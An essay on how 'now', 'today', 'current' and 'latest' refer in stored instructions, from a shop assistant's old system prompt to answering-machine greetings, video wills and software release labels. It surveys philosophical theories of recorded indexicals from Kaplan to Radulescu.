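# What "now", "today" and "latest" refer to in instructions carried out long after they were written

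## What delay does to "now", "today" and "latest"

What "now", "today", "current" and "latest" refer to depends on a time that the sentence usually leaves out. Someone who hears "the shop is open now" works out the time from the situation, usually without noticing. This is harder with a stored instruction, a text kept so that someone or something will act on it later, such as a note on a door, a statute, a will or a company's standing orders to an AI assistant. By the time anyone acts on the text, months or years may have passed, and its "today" could be any of several days.

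Suppose a shop that sells coffee machines has a chat assistant on its website that runs on a language model. On 3 March 2025 the owner writes the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation: "Recommend the latest model, quote the current price, mention today's offer. We are now closed on Mondays." (Here "model" means a coffee machine.) Nobody edits the prompt again. On 20 November 2026 a customer opens a chat. By then the assistant's language model has a knowledge cutoff of January 2026, meaning that its training data contain little or nothing from after that month.

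| Phrase | Reckoned from writing, 3 March 2025 | Reckoned from the knowledge cutoff, January 2026 | Reckoned from execution, 20 November 2026 | What a sensible employee would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the latest model" | the newest machine on sale in March 2025 | the newest machine in the training data | the newest machine on sale that day | the March 2025 and January 2026 readings |
| "the current price" | the price in March 2025 | the last price in the training data, if there is one | the price that day | the March 2025 and January 2026 readings |
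| "today's offer" | the offer of 3 March 2025 | an offer from about January 2026, if the data contain one | the offer that day | the March 2025 and January 2026 readings |
| "now closed on Mondays" | Monday closing as of March 2025 | Monday closing as of January 2026 | Monday closing as of November 2026 | the January 2026 reading, and the November 2026 reading too, since the owner could not have known |

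The employee can easily tell that the orders to recommend, quote and mention refer to November 2026, when she carries them out. A customer who wants the latest coffee machine then does not want the one from spring 2025, and an offer that ended twenty months ago is no use to anyone. She would not think of January 2026, because nobody involved had that month in mind. The table has a column for it only because a language model's knowledge ends at about that time, and the model can answer as if it were still the present.

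The line about Mondays, by contrast, is a report. In March 2025 the owner could tell someone to quote the November 2026 price without knowing it, but could not report the shop's hours for November 2026. So the employee takes "now closed on Mondays" as a fact about March 2025 that probably still holds. If the shop has since started opening on Mondays again, the line has become a stale instruction, meaning that it contains something that was true or apt when the owner wrote it but no longer is. No single time fits every phrase, even though one author wrote them all in one sitting.

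### Writing, reading and execution time

Writing time is when the author composes the instruction, reading time is when the reader or system takes it in, and execution time is when somebody acts on it. For a chat assistant, reading time and execution time are nearly the same, because the model receives the system prompt along with the conversation. For the employee, they can be months apart. Suppose she reads the owner's instructions on her first day at work, 1 June 2026, and serves the customer in November. If she memorized "today's offer" as the offer of 1 June, she interpreted "today" as the day she read the instructions, and she will get the offer wrong.

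The anchor of a time word is the time from which a reader measures it. A phrase has fixed reference when what it refers to is settled once and later changes in the world do not alter it. It has floating reference when the reader works out what it refers to each time they carry out the instruction.

*Now*, Ismail's paper on how artificial agents should represent the present, discusses a stored plan for crossing a street: if the walk light is on now, cross; otherwise do nothing. The "now" in the plan refers to whatever time the agent carries it out, not to when the plan was stored. But if the agent has stored the belief "it is raining now", that entry becomes false when the rain stops and has to be replaced.

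Ismail reviews a remedy from the computer scientists Lespérance and Levesque, who would replace every "now" in the agent's beliefs with a constant, in effect a time stamp. They would add one belief that equates the constant with the present, so that only this belief needs updating as time passes. Ismail objects that the agent would still erase a belief each time the clock advances and would not remember having held it. This objection matters more for minds than for the shop owner's prompt, but the difference between a plan and a belief is useful there because the prompt contains both. In the plan "quote the current price", "current" can refer to whenever the price is quoted, while the belief "we are now closed on Mondays" needs a date.

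### One rule, many days

The word "today" keeps the same meaning from one day to the next, but the day it refers to changes. David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977) is the usual starting point for explaining this. It calls words such as "I", "here", "now" and "today" indexicals. An indexical's reference depends on the context of use, and its meaning supplies a rule for finding that reference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, most theorists would add "current" to the list. The meaning of "latest" has more parts and needs separate treatment.

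Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning, character and content. A word's character is the fixed rule that a competent speaker knows, which for "today" is roughly "the day of the context". Its content is what the rule picks out in a given context. Suppose someone says "Today is beautiful" on Tuesday and again on Wednesday. The character is the same both times, but the content differs because the first utterance is about Tuesday and the second is about Wednesday, so one can be true and the other false. To repeat on Wednesday what she meant on Tuesday, the speaker has to say "Yesterday was beautiful", a point Kaplan took from Gottlob Frege.

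Kaplan represented both kinds of meaning as functions. A character takes a context and returns a content. A content takes a circumstance (a possible state of the world, usually at a time) and returns a truth value or a referent. With *c*₁ for Tuesday's context and *c*₂ for Wednesday's:

character("today")(*c*₁) = 4 March 2025

character("today")(*c*₂) = 5 March 2025

Once the context has fixed the day that "today" refers to, changing the circumstance doesn't alter it. The same is true of "now". Kaplan gives the example of a speaker who says, at a time *t*₀, "It will soon be the case that all that is now beautiful is faded." To check the prediction, one looks at whether the things that were beautiful at *t*₀ have faded by some later time *t*₁, because "now" still refers to *t*₀ even though the prediction is about the future.

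On this account, each use of "now" or "today" has a fixed reference, and a date could nearly replace it. In *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, Kaplan compared "I was insulted yesterday", as he might say it on a particular day, with a sentence giving his name and the date 20 April 1973. The two have roughly the same content, and the dated sentence has that content no matter who says it or when. So if "today's offer" in the shop's prompt refers to the day the prompt is carried out, as the employee assumes, Kaplan's rule must be applied to a new context at each execution. The rule for "today" does not determine where that new context comes from when the owner typed the words only once.

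Writing dates instead of words like "today" helps, particularly with reports like the one about Mondays, but a reader who acts on a dated instruction still has to know what day it is. Ismail, following an argument of the philosopher John Perry, illustrates this with a fire alarm. An agent that believes the alarm is sounding at 12:00 has no reason to leave the building unless it also believes that it is 12:00 now. Even if the owner had given the assistant a calendar with an offer for every day until 2030, the assistant would still need a way to find out that it is 20 November 2026.

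### Why conversation hides the problem

People talking face to face rarely have this problem. The hearer understands a sentence as the speaker says it and, if it is a request, often acts on it within a minute. The spoken equivalents of writing time, reading time and execution time are then so close that any of them can serve as the anchor for "now", "today" or "latest" without changing what the word refers to.

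In a footnote, Kaplan passes on a suggestion from the philosopher Keith Donnellan. If sound travelled so slowly that people typically heard a remark long after its speaker had made it, the language might contain two forms of "now", one for the time of speaking and one for the time of hearing. English has only one "now", even though writing has the same delay between production and reading.

Linguists distinguish coding time, when the author produces a message, from decoding time, when the reader takes it in, and they associate both terms with Charles Fillmore. In Fillmore's account in *Lectures on Deixis*, people can interpret words like "now" and "today" only by connecting the sentence to a context that includes who is communicating, where they are and when. Linguists call this dependence on the situation deixis. *From the subject's point of view*, a later study of deixis, applies the idea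 to a note on a colleague's office door reading "back in 10 minutes". The ten minutes run from the coding time, so a visitor who doesn't know when the note was written doesn't know how long to wait.

Suppose the colleague writes the note at 2:00 and a visitor arrives at 2:08. If the ten minutes run from coding time, the visitor waits two minutes. If they run from decoding time, the visitor waits ten, but so does anyone who arrives at 3:00 or the next morning, and the colleague is never due back. The old bar sign "Free beer tomorrow" is a deliberate use of the same mistake. So only coding time makes sense as the anchor for the door note.

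A differently worded note on the same door can move the anchor of "now" from coding time to decoding time. Briciu, in *Indexicals and Communicative Affordances*, considers an office note that reads "I am not here now. Come back later!" Readers take its "now" to be the time when they read it, wherever and whenever it was written. Notes like this are a problem for what Radulescu (2025), in *On Detonating*, calls a simple view, that "now" picks out the time of the speech act in which somebody uses it. Philosophers have argued over such notes for decades as the answering machine puzzle.

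### What the words mean, what the author intended, what the reader should do

Sometimes people who seem to disagree about a time word can all be right, because they are answering different questions. One person says that "today" means the day of the context, which is a claim about the word's meaning. Another says that the owner obviously wanted customers to hear about the offer of the day, which is a claim about what the owner intended. A third says that the assistant should look the offer up before mentioning it, which is a claim about what to do.

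Kaplan said explicitly that his theory was about word meaning, not speaker's meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, "tomorrow" refers to the day after the day of the context, whichever day the speaker has in mind. An owner who writes "tomorrow" on a Monday, thinking it is Tuesday, therefore refers to Tuesday, not Wednesday.

Salmon points out in *Demonstrating and Necessity* that a person can understand a sentence containing "tomorrow" and still be unable to know which proposition it expressed, because they don't know which day "tomorrow" was. A language model with faultless English is in the same position if nothing in its context gives the date.

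The meanings of "now" and "today" also don't settle how long a period they cover. Kaplan admitted that "now" is vague in this way, and in the encyclopedia's example "Today we ride in automobiles rather than in horse-drawn carriages", "today" covers decades. The "now" in "now closed on Mondays" also covers a period with no stated end, so the employee can't tell from the sentence alone whether November 2026 still falls within it.

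An author's intention may determine what a word refers to when its dictionary meaning leaves that open. Briciu gives the example of a video will. In one recorded sentence, the speaker mentions meeting a lawyer "today", before making the tape. In another, the speaker tells the children that "today" they all had a call from the attorney and that they are now rich. Although both sentences are recorded on the same kind of device, "today" refers to the day of recording in the first and the day of playback in the second. Briciu attributes the difference to which day the speaker meant.

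What a description refers to can also depend on what the writer intended. Nunberg (1993), in *Indexicality and Deixis*, uses the sentence "The President of the United States could have been short", in which the subject can mean either a particular man (George Bush, in his example) or whoever is President. "The latest model" has the same two readings. The owner may have meant whichever machine is newest when a customer asks. Or the owner may have meant the particular machine that was newest in March 2025, perhaps because there were forty of them in the stockroom.

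Even an employee who knows that the owner meant the newest machine and the price of the day has to decide what to do when the November price is missing from the system. She can quote the old price with a warning, tell the customer that she doesn't know, or telephone the owner. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how hard the price is to check.

Sometimes the right response to an instruction is to do nothing. Briciu describes a note reading "I am not here now" that the wind blows off an office door before anyone has read it, and that somebody finds years later and miles away. The finder can read the note and guess what its writer wanted, but on Briciu's view the writer never said anything about that place or time, so the finder has nothing to act on. Much the same may be true of a line that a developer copies from an old system prompt into a new one for a different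 shop, though the model has no weathered paper to suggest that the line is old and came from somewhere else.

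## Philosophical theories of "now" in recorded messages

Callers who heard an answering machine say "I am not here now" took the greeting to be true when nobody was home, but on Kaplan's account of indexicals it could not be true. Sidelle (1991) gave this conflict its usual name in *The Answering Machine Paradox*, while admitting that a note on a scrap of paper would raise the same problem.

Kaplan represented a context by four things: an agent (normally the speaker), a time, a place and a possible world. His rules lead to the conflict in five steps, of which the first three follow Briciu's reconstruction:

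1. To find what an indexical refers to, one applies its fixed rule, or character, to the context in which someone utters it.
2. "I" picks out the agent of that context, "here" its place and "now" its time.
3. The agent is always at the place of the context at the time of the context.
4. Therefore "I am here now" is true in every context, and "I am not here now" is false in every context.
5. Yet callers judge a recorded "I am not here now" to be true, and they are judging what the sentence literally says.

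Kaplan took the third step partly because a context stands for a situation in which somebody could speak, and in ordinary conversation nobody speaks at a place while being somewhere else. He also thought that anyone who understands "I am here now" can see that an utterance of it must be true. The speaker might have stayed in bed that day, so the fact she reports is not a necessary one, but the sentence is true whenever she says it in person.

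Suppose Ann records her greeting in her flat at 9:00 on Monday and goes out, and a friend rings at 15:00. There are two contexts to consider:

recording: ⟨Ann, Monday 9:00, the flat, the actual world⟩

call: ⟨Ann, Monday 15:00, the flat, the actual world⟩

The greeting is false in the context of its recording, because Ann was standing beside the machine. It would be true in the context of the call, because Ann is not in the flat at 15:00. But Kaplan called contexts improper when the speaker is not at the place at the given time, and he left them out of his theory.

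An example in Åkerman's *Indexicals and Reference-Shifting* shows how little the time of recording determines what "now" refers to. Mrs Horne is recording the greeting "I cannot take your call now" at the same instant that her secretary tells someone who wants to see her, "Mrs Horne is busy now." The secretary's "now" refers to that instant, but a caller who reaches the machine hours later takes Mrs Horne's "now" to mean the time of the call.

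### Speaking while absent

Sidelle solves the problem by giving up the claim that speakers are always present at their own utterances. A person who records a greeting arranges to utter it later, and the utterance takes place when the machine plays the recording. Sidelle compares this with putting a bomb on a plane. The bomber destroys the plane when the bomb explodes, though she may be thousands of miles away. She started the causal process earlier, but we date her action by its effect. In the same way, Ann utters her greeting at 15:00, wherever she has gone. Under Kaplan's ordinary rules, "now" then refers to 15:00 and "here" to the flat, so the greeting is true.

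Briciu develops this by distinguishing tokens from utterances. A token is a physical instance of a word or sentence, such as a sound or a mark in ink. An utterance is an act of communication that somebody performs with a token. A traffic officer who holds up a STOP sign is telling people to stop, but the person who made the sign was not. Several officers can use the same sign. When Ann records her greeting, she only makes a token, which she uses every time the phone rings. Other recordings preserve an utterance that has already happened. A tourist who films herself at a landmark and says "I am here now!" is speaking as she films, so her "now" is the time of filming even if her friends watch months later.

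The theory works best for public announcements. Briciu imagines a station master who records "The fast train now approaching platform one does not stop here" and a warning to stand back, then programs the loudspeakers to play the recording according to the timetable. One day it plays while she is asleep at home. Intuitively, she informed and warned the passengers when the train was coming, not when she made the recording.

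Roy Sorensen objected that the theory lets the dead make assertions. He started from G. E. Moore's observation that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining but I do not believe it", even though it could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something imply that they believe it as they speak. A dead woman has no beliefs, so on Sorensen's view she cannot be asserting "I am dead" when her children watch a video in which she says it. He took such a recording to be a mere display of words.

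Briciu replies that Moore's condition fits conversation in person and needs different timing for recordings. When the woman records the video, she must believe that the sentence will be true at the time she intends her children to hear it. When that time comes, she must not believe the opposite. She can meet both conditions even if she has died by then. A man who programs his office voicemail to tell callers that he is out, comes back early and lets it play anyway breaks the second condition, which fits the intuition that he has lied to them. The drawback of the reply is that recorded assertions need a separate set of conditions, but the sleeping station master is a reason to accept them that has nothing to do with death, since she has no belief about the approaching train either.

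However, "now" cannot refer to the time of playback in every message. Jonathan Cohen proposed a simpler theory related to Sidelle's, in which "here" and "now" always refer to the place and time at which a token reaches its audience, as when a machine plays a greeting. Michaelson, in *Shifty Characters*, objects with the example of a postcard that reads "It is beautiful here now." If Cohen's rule covered postcards, the card would be about the weather where the recipient lives. Connolly (2017), in *I'm Here Now, But I Won't Be Here When You Get This*, adds the example of a host's note to a guest: "I'm about to go out now but I should be back before you arrive." The "now" in this note has to refer to the time of writing.

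Briciu can handle both messages by treating them, like the tourist's film, as records of something the author said while writing. But such a record differs from a later utterance only in when the author meant to be speaking, and a reader may have no way to find that out.

A single sentence can also combine the context of recording with that of playback. In one of Briciu's examples, a woman recording a video will on a beach says that "today" she met her lawyer to go over the details, and in the same sentence mentions the office "here" that her heirs are "now" seeing for the first time. "Today" is the day of recording, while "here" and "now" refer to the place and time of playback. Kaplan's framework gives each sentence only one context, so it has difficulty with such cases, and Briciu concedes that his own theory does too. He mentions, without endorsing it, Mark McCullagh's proposal to give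 such a sentence several contexts, one for each part.

### The context the author has in mind

Stefano Predelli's theory explicitly relies on the author's intention. An author can choose the context in which readers and listeners should interpret an indexical, even one in which nobody utters it. Ann intends "here" and "now" to refer to the flat at the time of each call, while "I" still refers to her. The writer of a postcard normally intends "here" and "now" to refer to the place and time of writing. Predelli therefore rejects the first step of the argument, and also allows the improper contexts that Kaplan excluded. His theory is attractive because it explains both the greeting and the postcard with one principle, without having to decide when an utterance took place.

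The principle also lets speakers refer to too much. Connolly points out that on Predelli's theory, "now" refers to a time in 1971 if the author intends it to be interpreted at that time. Michaelson imagines that his office-mate is out sick and her students are waiting outside the office they share. He opens the door and shouts "I am not here now", intending a context in which she is the speaker. If his intention determines what the words refer to, he has said something true about her, though hardly any student would understand it that way.

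Predelli answers that what listeners understand from a sentence with indexicals is a poor guide to its literal content. But as Michaelson replies, the evidence against Kaplan was what callers understood from the greeting. If that evidence is unreliable, there is no reason to abandon Kaplan's simpler rules. I have not found a reply that defends Predelli against this, and his difficulty pushes the debate towards theories that limit what authors can choose.

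Romdenh-Romluc proposes such a limit, holding that the right context is the one an ideally informed and attentive audience would recognise. On this view, "now" could refer to 1971 only if such an audience could tell that it should. But even a sensible author's intentions can conflict. Radulescu describes someone who writes "now" on a card, intending it to refer both to the time of reading and to 22 January 2018, the day she expects her friend to read it. If the card arrives late, no time satisfies both intentions.

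### A rule for each medium

Michaelson attributes the limits to convention. "Now" always refers to the time of the context, but the medium determines which time that is. In face-to-face speech and on postcards, it is the time of production, and on answering machines, it is the time of playback. This changes the second step of the argument, because a single rule of reference no longer covers every medium.

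On his account, the conventions arise the way David Lewis thought conventions generally do. People repeatedly face a coordination problem that has several workable solutions, and they mainly need to pick the same one. The first owners of answering machines could have used "now" to mean the time of recording. Once most of them used it to mean the time of the call, anyone who did otherwise risked confusing callers.

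The best evidence for the theory is that callers have little choice in how to interpret the message. Michaelson thinks that a caller who hears "I am not here now" on a machine and takes it to be about the time of recording has failed to understand the sentence at a basic level. A convention explains this better than a guess about a stranger's intentions would. He applies the same idea to a greeting that John Perry is said to have used: "I am here now, of course, but not when you're hearing this." This greeting contradicts itself under the machine convention, so callers have to fall back on the rule for speech to make sense of it, and that effort is part of the joke.

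Video wills are the hard case, because "today" in them can mean either the day of recording or the day of viewing. Michaelson accepts both uses and concludes that no single convention has emerged yet. Radulescu agrees about wills but sees no pressure toward a single rule in any medium. He also borrows a case in which Homer leaves a note for the butler on the butler's bed and Marge finds it. If the note mentions "your" leaking pen, the pen is the butler's, whoever reads the note first, because Homer's intention determines the reference, not the medium.

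Connolly's more technical objection concerns voicemail. The phone company plays the greeting from a processing centre, so the centre is the place of playback, but callers take "here" to mean the address they dialled. Michaelson could probably answer this objection by rewording the rule for "here". The two uses of "today" in wills are a more serious problem, because no single rule can yield both, however it is worded.

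### Keeping Kaplan's rules

Other philosophers reject the fifth step's assumption that callers are judging what the greeting literally says. This lets them keep Kaplan's rules unchanged and explain callers' understanding in another way.

According to Michaelson, Graham Stevens argued in 2009 that Kaplan's theory applies only to utterances and that nobody asserts anything when a machine plays a greeting. Stevens later compared recorded messages to quotations that an author prepares for display. This comparison preserves Kaplan's rules but does not explain how callers learn anything from a display. Briciu adds that treating the message as a display cannot account for the station master's warning, which seems to be a real warning.

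Connolly explains recorded messages as a kind of make-believe. Suppose a girl pretends that her bicycle is a horse. Her mother sees the bicycle out in the rain and tells her that the horse is getting wet, joining the game to report a fact about the bicycle. Similarly, a caller who hears the recorded message "I am not here now" recognises a game in which the owner of the voice is speaking at the place and time of the call. Within the game, the sentence is true only if the owner is away, so the caller learns that she is. If the recorded "now" literally refers to anything, it refers to the time of recording.

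The main dispute is over a test from Paul Grice. If a speaker merely implies something, she should be able to take it back without contradicting herself. For example, "Laura and Danny had a kid and got married" suggests that the child came first, and the speaker can add "but not in that order". Michaelson applies the test to the greeting by having the owner add that he is at home at the time of the call. This sounds contradictory, which suggests that "now" literally refers to the time of the call.

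Åkerman answers that the test is useless here because, once the owner takes back the implied message, only the literal one remains, and that was already absurd on Kaplan's rules. Connolly therefore replaces "here" with "at home", so that the literal message can be true. He imagines someone who buys an answering machine and records the greeting before leaving the shop: "I am not at home now: I'm recording this in the shop." The speaker adds that he may or may not be at home when the machine plays it. This would baffle callers, who would then take it as a pedant's joke, but they would not find it contradictory.

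The joke shows that callers can interpret a greeting relative to the time of recording if the wording prompts them to, but not that ordinary greetings literally refer to that time, since Predelli could say that the pedant chose a different context. Flera (2024), in *Deictic center split in delayed interpretation paradoxes*, finds explanations that rely on this literal meaning unsatisfactory for another reason. On Grice's picture, speakers are normally responsible for the truth of what they literally say, so people who record ordinary greetings would be responsible for a falsehood.

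In Åkerman's own explanation, listeners understand "now" from the surrounding words, without pretence or a chain of reasoning. When a waiter says that the ham sandwich has left without paying, listeners think of the customer straight away, because the rest of the sentence fits a person and not a sandwich. Similarly, someone who knows how answering machines work knows that "now" could mean the time of recording or the time of playback, and the surrounding words fit one better than the other. "Leave a message" better fits the time of playback, while Perry's greeting better fits the time of recording.

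Only some times are available for "now" to refer to. If a colleague phones Mrs Horne to ask whether she will be at the office at nine tomorrow, she cannot answer "Yes, I will be there now", even though both of them have nine o'clock in mind. In a live call there is no gap between producing and hearing the words, so "now" can refer only to the time of the call. Åkerman leaves open exactly how a time must relate to the message to be available, and he offers his explanation to defenders of several theories of literal meaning, not only Kaplan's.

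He also gives the example of a sign in a lift that reads, "If the elevator stops between two floors, press the emergency button." Taken literally, it tells passengers to press the button whenever the lift stops at floor 2, which lies between floors 1 and 3. Hardly anyone notices this reading. Even people who write simple, careful instructions rely on readers to fill in what they meant.

### Detonation conditions

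Radulescu's theory starts from a doubt about when a speech act takes place. Suppose someone writes a note before leaving for work, and someone else reads it later: "It's raining now, so I'm not biking to work." "Now" clearly refers to the time of writing. It is much less clear whether the writer told the reader about the rain at the time of writing, at the time of reading, or over the whole period between them. Radulescu reports that he has no clear intuition about this, and that people who do have one contradict each other. A theory that derives the reference of "now" from the time of the speech act would therefore explain something clear in terms of something unclear.

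He finds the same obscurity in actions that don't involve language. Suppose one man shoots another, who dies of the wound some time later in a different place. Donald Davidson held that the killing happened at the time of the shot, so the victim was killed before he died. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that it lasted from the shot to the death, so the killer was still killing the victim long after firing. Other philosophers have separated the action from the event, or called the time vague. It is similarly unclear when I boil the water if I set a kettle's timer to boil it sixteen hours from now.

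Sidelle used delayed actions to argue that a recorded utterance happens when it is played back. Radulescu argues that philosophers cannot agree on when delayed actions happen, so a theory of "now" should not depend on the answer. He and Briciu agree that if the train stops at the platform despite the station master's recorded message, people can accuse her of having asserted something false. Briciu infers that she made the assertion during playback. Radulescu infers only that her "now" had come to refer to the time of playback and that she was responsible for the message.

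In place of the time of the speech act he puts what he calls detonation conditions, developing an idea of Andy Egan's. Somebody has to use a token of "now" for it to refer at all; a word written for handwriting practice refers to nothing. Once somebody has used it, it refers as follows:

a token of "now" refers to time *t* if and only if its detonation conditions hold at *t*

A token of "now" with a very short fuse refers to the moment it is produced, as in ordinary speech or a postcard saying that the sun is now finally out. A token with a trigger gets its reference when someone reads or hears it, and some triggers require a particular person. Other messages work like a shotgun, with a separate referent for each reader. Egan's example is a billboard that reads "Jesus loves you", where "you" refers to each person who reads it. Similarly, an office note that reads "I'm not in right now" refers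 to a new time at each reading, for as long as its author leaves the note on the door.

The basic theory leaves open what determines a token's conditions. In the full version, which Radulescu believes but does not defend at length, the author's intention selects them from a short list that competent speakers know. This is the main difference from Predelli's theory. An author cannot make "now" refer to 1971 just by wanting it to, because no established condition would produce that result. But she can use it to refer to the time of reading without knowing when that will be. Speakers who try to add a condition to the list, perhaps to suit a new means of communication, are trying to change what the word can mean.

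The theory has fewer commitments than its rivals and covers more of the examples. Its weak point is the list, which has several entries but is incomplete. Radulescu also admits that he is unsure how detonation conditions relate to Kaplan's notion of character. Where people have no settled practice, the theory doesn't determine what "now" refers to.

### Three messages

Three cases separate the theories better than the greeting does: the rain note, the message that a dead woman's children watch on video, and a note read too late. In the late note, Predelli's example, a woman leaves "I am not here now" for a man she expects home at 6 p.m. She means "now" to refer to 6 p.m., but he reads the note at 10 p.m. Suppose she was out at six and back by nine. Then the note is true if "now" refers to six and false if it refers to ten.

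Some entries in the table apply a theory to a message that its author did not discuss.

| Theory | What it gives up | "It's raining now" in the morning note | "Today you all received a phone call", played after the author's death | "I am not here now", intended for 6 p.m. and read at 10 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidelle | that speakers are present at their utterances | the morning, if the writer was speaking as she wrote | the day of playback | 6 p.m. |
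| Briciu | that speakers are present at their utterances | the morning, as a record of an utterance | the day of playback | nothing |
| Predelli | that reference comes from the context of utterance | the morning | the day of playback | 6 p.m. |
| Michaelson | that one rule covers every medium | the morning, if notes follow the postcard rule | no settled convention | 10 p.m., if notes follow the answering machine rule |
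| Connolly | that callers judge literal content | the morning | literally the day of recording, if anything; the children understand the day of playback | literally the time of writing, if anything; the reader probably understands 10 p.m. |
| Åkerman | that callers must be judging literal content | the morning, because of the wording | the children understand the day of playback | the reader probably understands 10 p.m. |
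| Radulescu | that "now" depends on the time of the speech act | the morning | the day of playback | 10 p.m. or no verdict, depending on the intention |

Michaelson would need different rules for the rain note and the late note to get the entries shown, even though they share a medium. Stevens, who also keeps Kaplan's rules, would presumably deny that the dead woman asserts anything when the recording is played.

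Even close allies disagree about the late note. According to Radulescu, Sidelle holds that an utterance takes place at 6 p.m., although nothing happens in the house then. Briciu holds that the woman's plan misfired and that she uttered nothing. In his view, 6 p.m. seems right because she would have made an utterance then if the man had come home on time. Dodd and Sweeney favor 10 p.m. in *Indexicals and utterance production* (2010), which distinguishes the agent, the tokening of a sentence and the agent's chosen means of communicating it.

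Radulescu thinks the story leaves out an important detail about what the woman intends. In one version, she intends "now" to take effect at 6 p.m., when she expects the man to read the note. People have no established practice of choosing in advance the hour when the word takes effect, so Radulescu has no clear intuition about what it refers to. In the other version, she intends it to take effect whenever the man reads the note, and merely believes he will do so at six. Then "now" refers to 10 p.m., when he reads it, despite her mistake. The distinction is useful for other messages too, because a belief about when someone will read a message is easy to mistake for part of what the message means.

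### Judgements and grammar

All these verdicts rest on philosophers' intuitions about invented cases, not on experiments with ordinary speakers. Connolly, who comes closest to testing other people's intuitions, reports that hearing a greeting makes him imagine its owner speaking to him, and that most of the people he asked, though not all, said the same. Briciu concedes that intuitions are weak about a video will played before the person who made it has died. Philosophers disagree about whether "now" in the late note refers to six, ten or nothing, and a survey might find the public just as divided.

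The grammar of Roman letters provides evidence that does not depend on intuitions about puzzles. Roman letter-writers sometimes described their own present in past tenses, because it would be past by the time the letter arrived. Cicero once told Atticus that he "had" nothing to write, since he had heard no news and had answered all of Atticus's letters "the day before". In English we would write "I have nothing to write" and "yesterday". Cicero was describing his situation when he wrote, but he worded it from the time when Atticus would read it. Roman writers could also use the present tense as we do, so they could anchor a letter to either time. This choice fits Radulescu's short list better than it fits a single rule for letters, though Predelli could accommodate it too.

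Flera looks for evidence in Polish, where a sentence denying that someone is at a place puts that person in the genitive case, while the positive sentence uses the nominative. Flera suggests that the genitive marks a mental distance from the absent person. She uses this to motivate a theory that links the speaker at the time of recording with the speaker's absence at playback. She does not claim that the genitive itself shifts the reference of indexicals, and the Polish evidence is more relevant to the absent "I" than to the time of "now".

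### When the author did not expect a delay

Suppose the owner of the coffee-machine shop leaves a note in the stockroom at 4 p.m. on Friday: "Send out today's orders now." She expects the evening assistant to find it within the hour, but he has gone home ill. A colleague finds the note on Monday morning, when Friday's orders are still on the shelf and Monday's are coming in. It is too late to send anything on Friday, but the colleague still needs to know whether "today's orders" means Friday's or Monday's.

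For Predelli they are Friday's, because Friday is the context the owner had in mind. Romdenh-Romluc would presumably agree, since an ideally informed reader would know when the owner wrote the note and what she expected. For Michaelson the answer would depend on the convention for stockroom notes, whatever the owner foresaw. If by convention "today" in such notes means the day they are read, it refers to Monday. If the shop has never used notes before, there may be no convention to apply.

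On Connolly's theory, "today" literally refers to Friday. The colleague could take it to mean Monday only by recognising a game in which the owner is speaking to her on Monday morning. Åkerman's explanation depends more on what the colleague knows. If the note has no date and she assumes it has just been written, she will think of Monday's orders and not notice an alternative. If she knows it is three days old, she can consider both days, and the unsent boxes on the shelf suggest Friday.

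On Radulescu's distinction, the owner's "today" refers to Friday if she meant the day of writing, and to Monday if she meant the day of reading, even though she expected that to be Friday. She may never have chosen between the two, because she thought they were the same day.

Briciu's account leaves the same uncertainty, but the result is stranger. If the owner was giving the order as she wrote, the note preserves an order about Friday. If she was arranging to give it on Friday evening, the arrangement failed, and she has not ordered anything. In that case, a colleague who sends out Friday's boxes is making a good guess about what the owner wants, but nobody has told her to send them.

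## How "current", "recent" and "latest" differ from "now"

Suppose the stockroom note has a second line: "Put the latest catalogue in each box." The colleague who finds it on Monday may decide that "today" in the first line means Friday, but "the latest catalogue" refers to an object, and she can't identify it from the date alone. She also has to know whether the draft on the owner's desk counts, whether the catalogue with 2027 on its cover is later than the one printed last week, and whether she can use one that is still in the printer's van.

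"Now" and "today" name a time, while "the latest catalogue" and "the current price" describe a thing, and different things fit the description at different times. Someone who knows only that it is 20 November 2026 knows what "today" refers to, but still has to look up the current price.

### What "latest" leaves open

What "the latest *X*" refers to depends on the class of things *X*, an ordering that ranks them, a test of whether each is available, and a time.

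latest(*X*, ≺, *A*, *t*) = the *x* in *X* such that *A*(*x*, *t*) holds, and *y* ≺ *x* for every other *y* in *X* for which *A*(*y*, *t*) holds

The function returns the highest-ranked class member among those available by time *t*. It returns nothing if no member is available or if two tie for first.

Software shows why all four inputs matter. Suppose the manufacturer of the shop's coffee machines updates their software. Developers often maintain two branches, an old one that gets only fixes and a new one that gets new features. The releases below are invented.

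| Release | Date | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9.0 | 10 January 2025 | finished release, old branch |
| 3.0.0 | 12 February 2025 | first finished release of the new branch |
| 2.9.1 | 27 February 2025 | security repair to the old branch |
| 3.1.0-beta | 1 March 2025 | test release, new branch |
| 3.1.0 | 14 April 2025 | finished release, new branch |
| 3.2.0 | 9 November 2026 | finished release, new branch |
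| 2.9.2 | 16 November 2026 | repair to the old branch |
| 3.3.0 | 18 November 2026 | finished release, new branch; machines in the shop's country cannot install it until December |

The owner's prompt, written on 3 March 2025, tells the assistant to help customers install "the latest version". Depending on the inputs, that could be any of six releases:

| What counts | 3 March 2025, by date | 3 March 2025, by number | 20 November 2026, by date | 20 November 2026, by number |
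|---|---|---|---|---|
| finished releases that customers can install | 2.9.1 | 3.0.0 | 2.9.2 | 3.2.0 |
| finished releases published anywhere | 2.9.1 | 3.0.0 | 3.3.0 | 3.3.0 |
| installable releases, including tests | 3.1.0-beta | 3.1.0-beta | 2.9.2 | 3.2.0 |

Ordering by date and ordering by version number disagree whenever a repair to the old branch comes out after a release of the new one. GitHub, a website where developers publish code, once treated the most recently created release as the latest and used the version number only to break ties, according to its *Explicitly set the latest release* (2022). Under that rule, 2.9.1 would have been the latest release on 3 March 2025, although 3.0.0 had been out for more than two weeks. Publishers can now choose which release gets the label, but a newly published release gets it by default, so a repair to an old branch is still labelled "latest"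 if its publisher forgets the setting. GitHub's developer documentation also excludes drafts and prereleases from "latest", which partly settles which kinds of release count.

Neither release date nor version number is the right way to order releases for every customer. If a customer's older machine can run only the 2.9 branch, only releases in that branch count, and both orderings pick 2.9.1. "Newest" suggests date more strongly than "latest" does. On 3 March, 2.9.1 is naturally called the newest release because it came out most recently, but "the latest version" can also mean the one furthest along in the series, which is 3.0.0.

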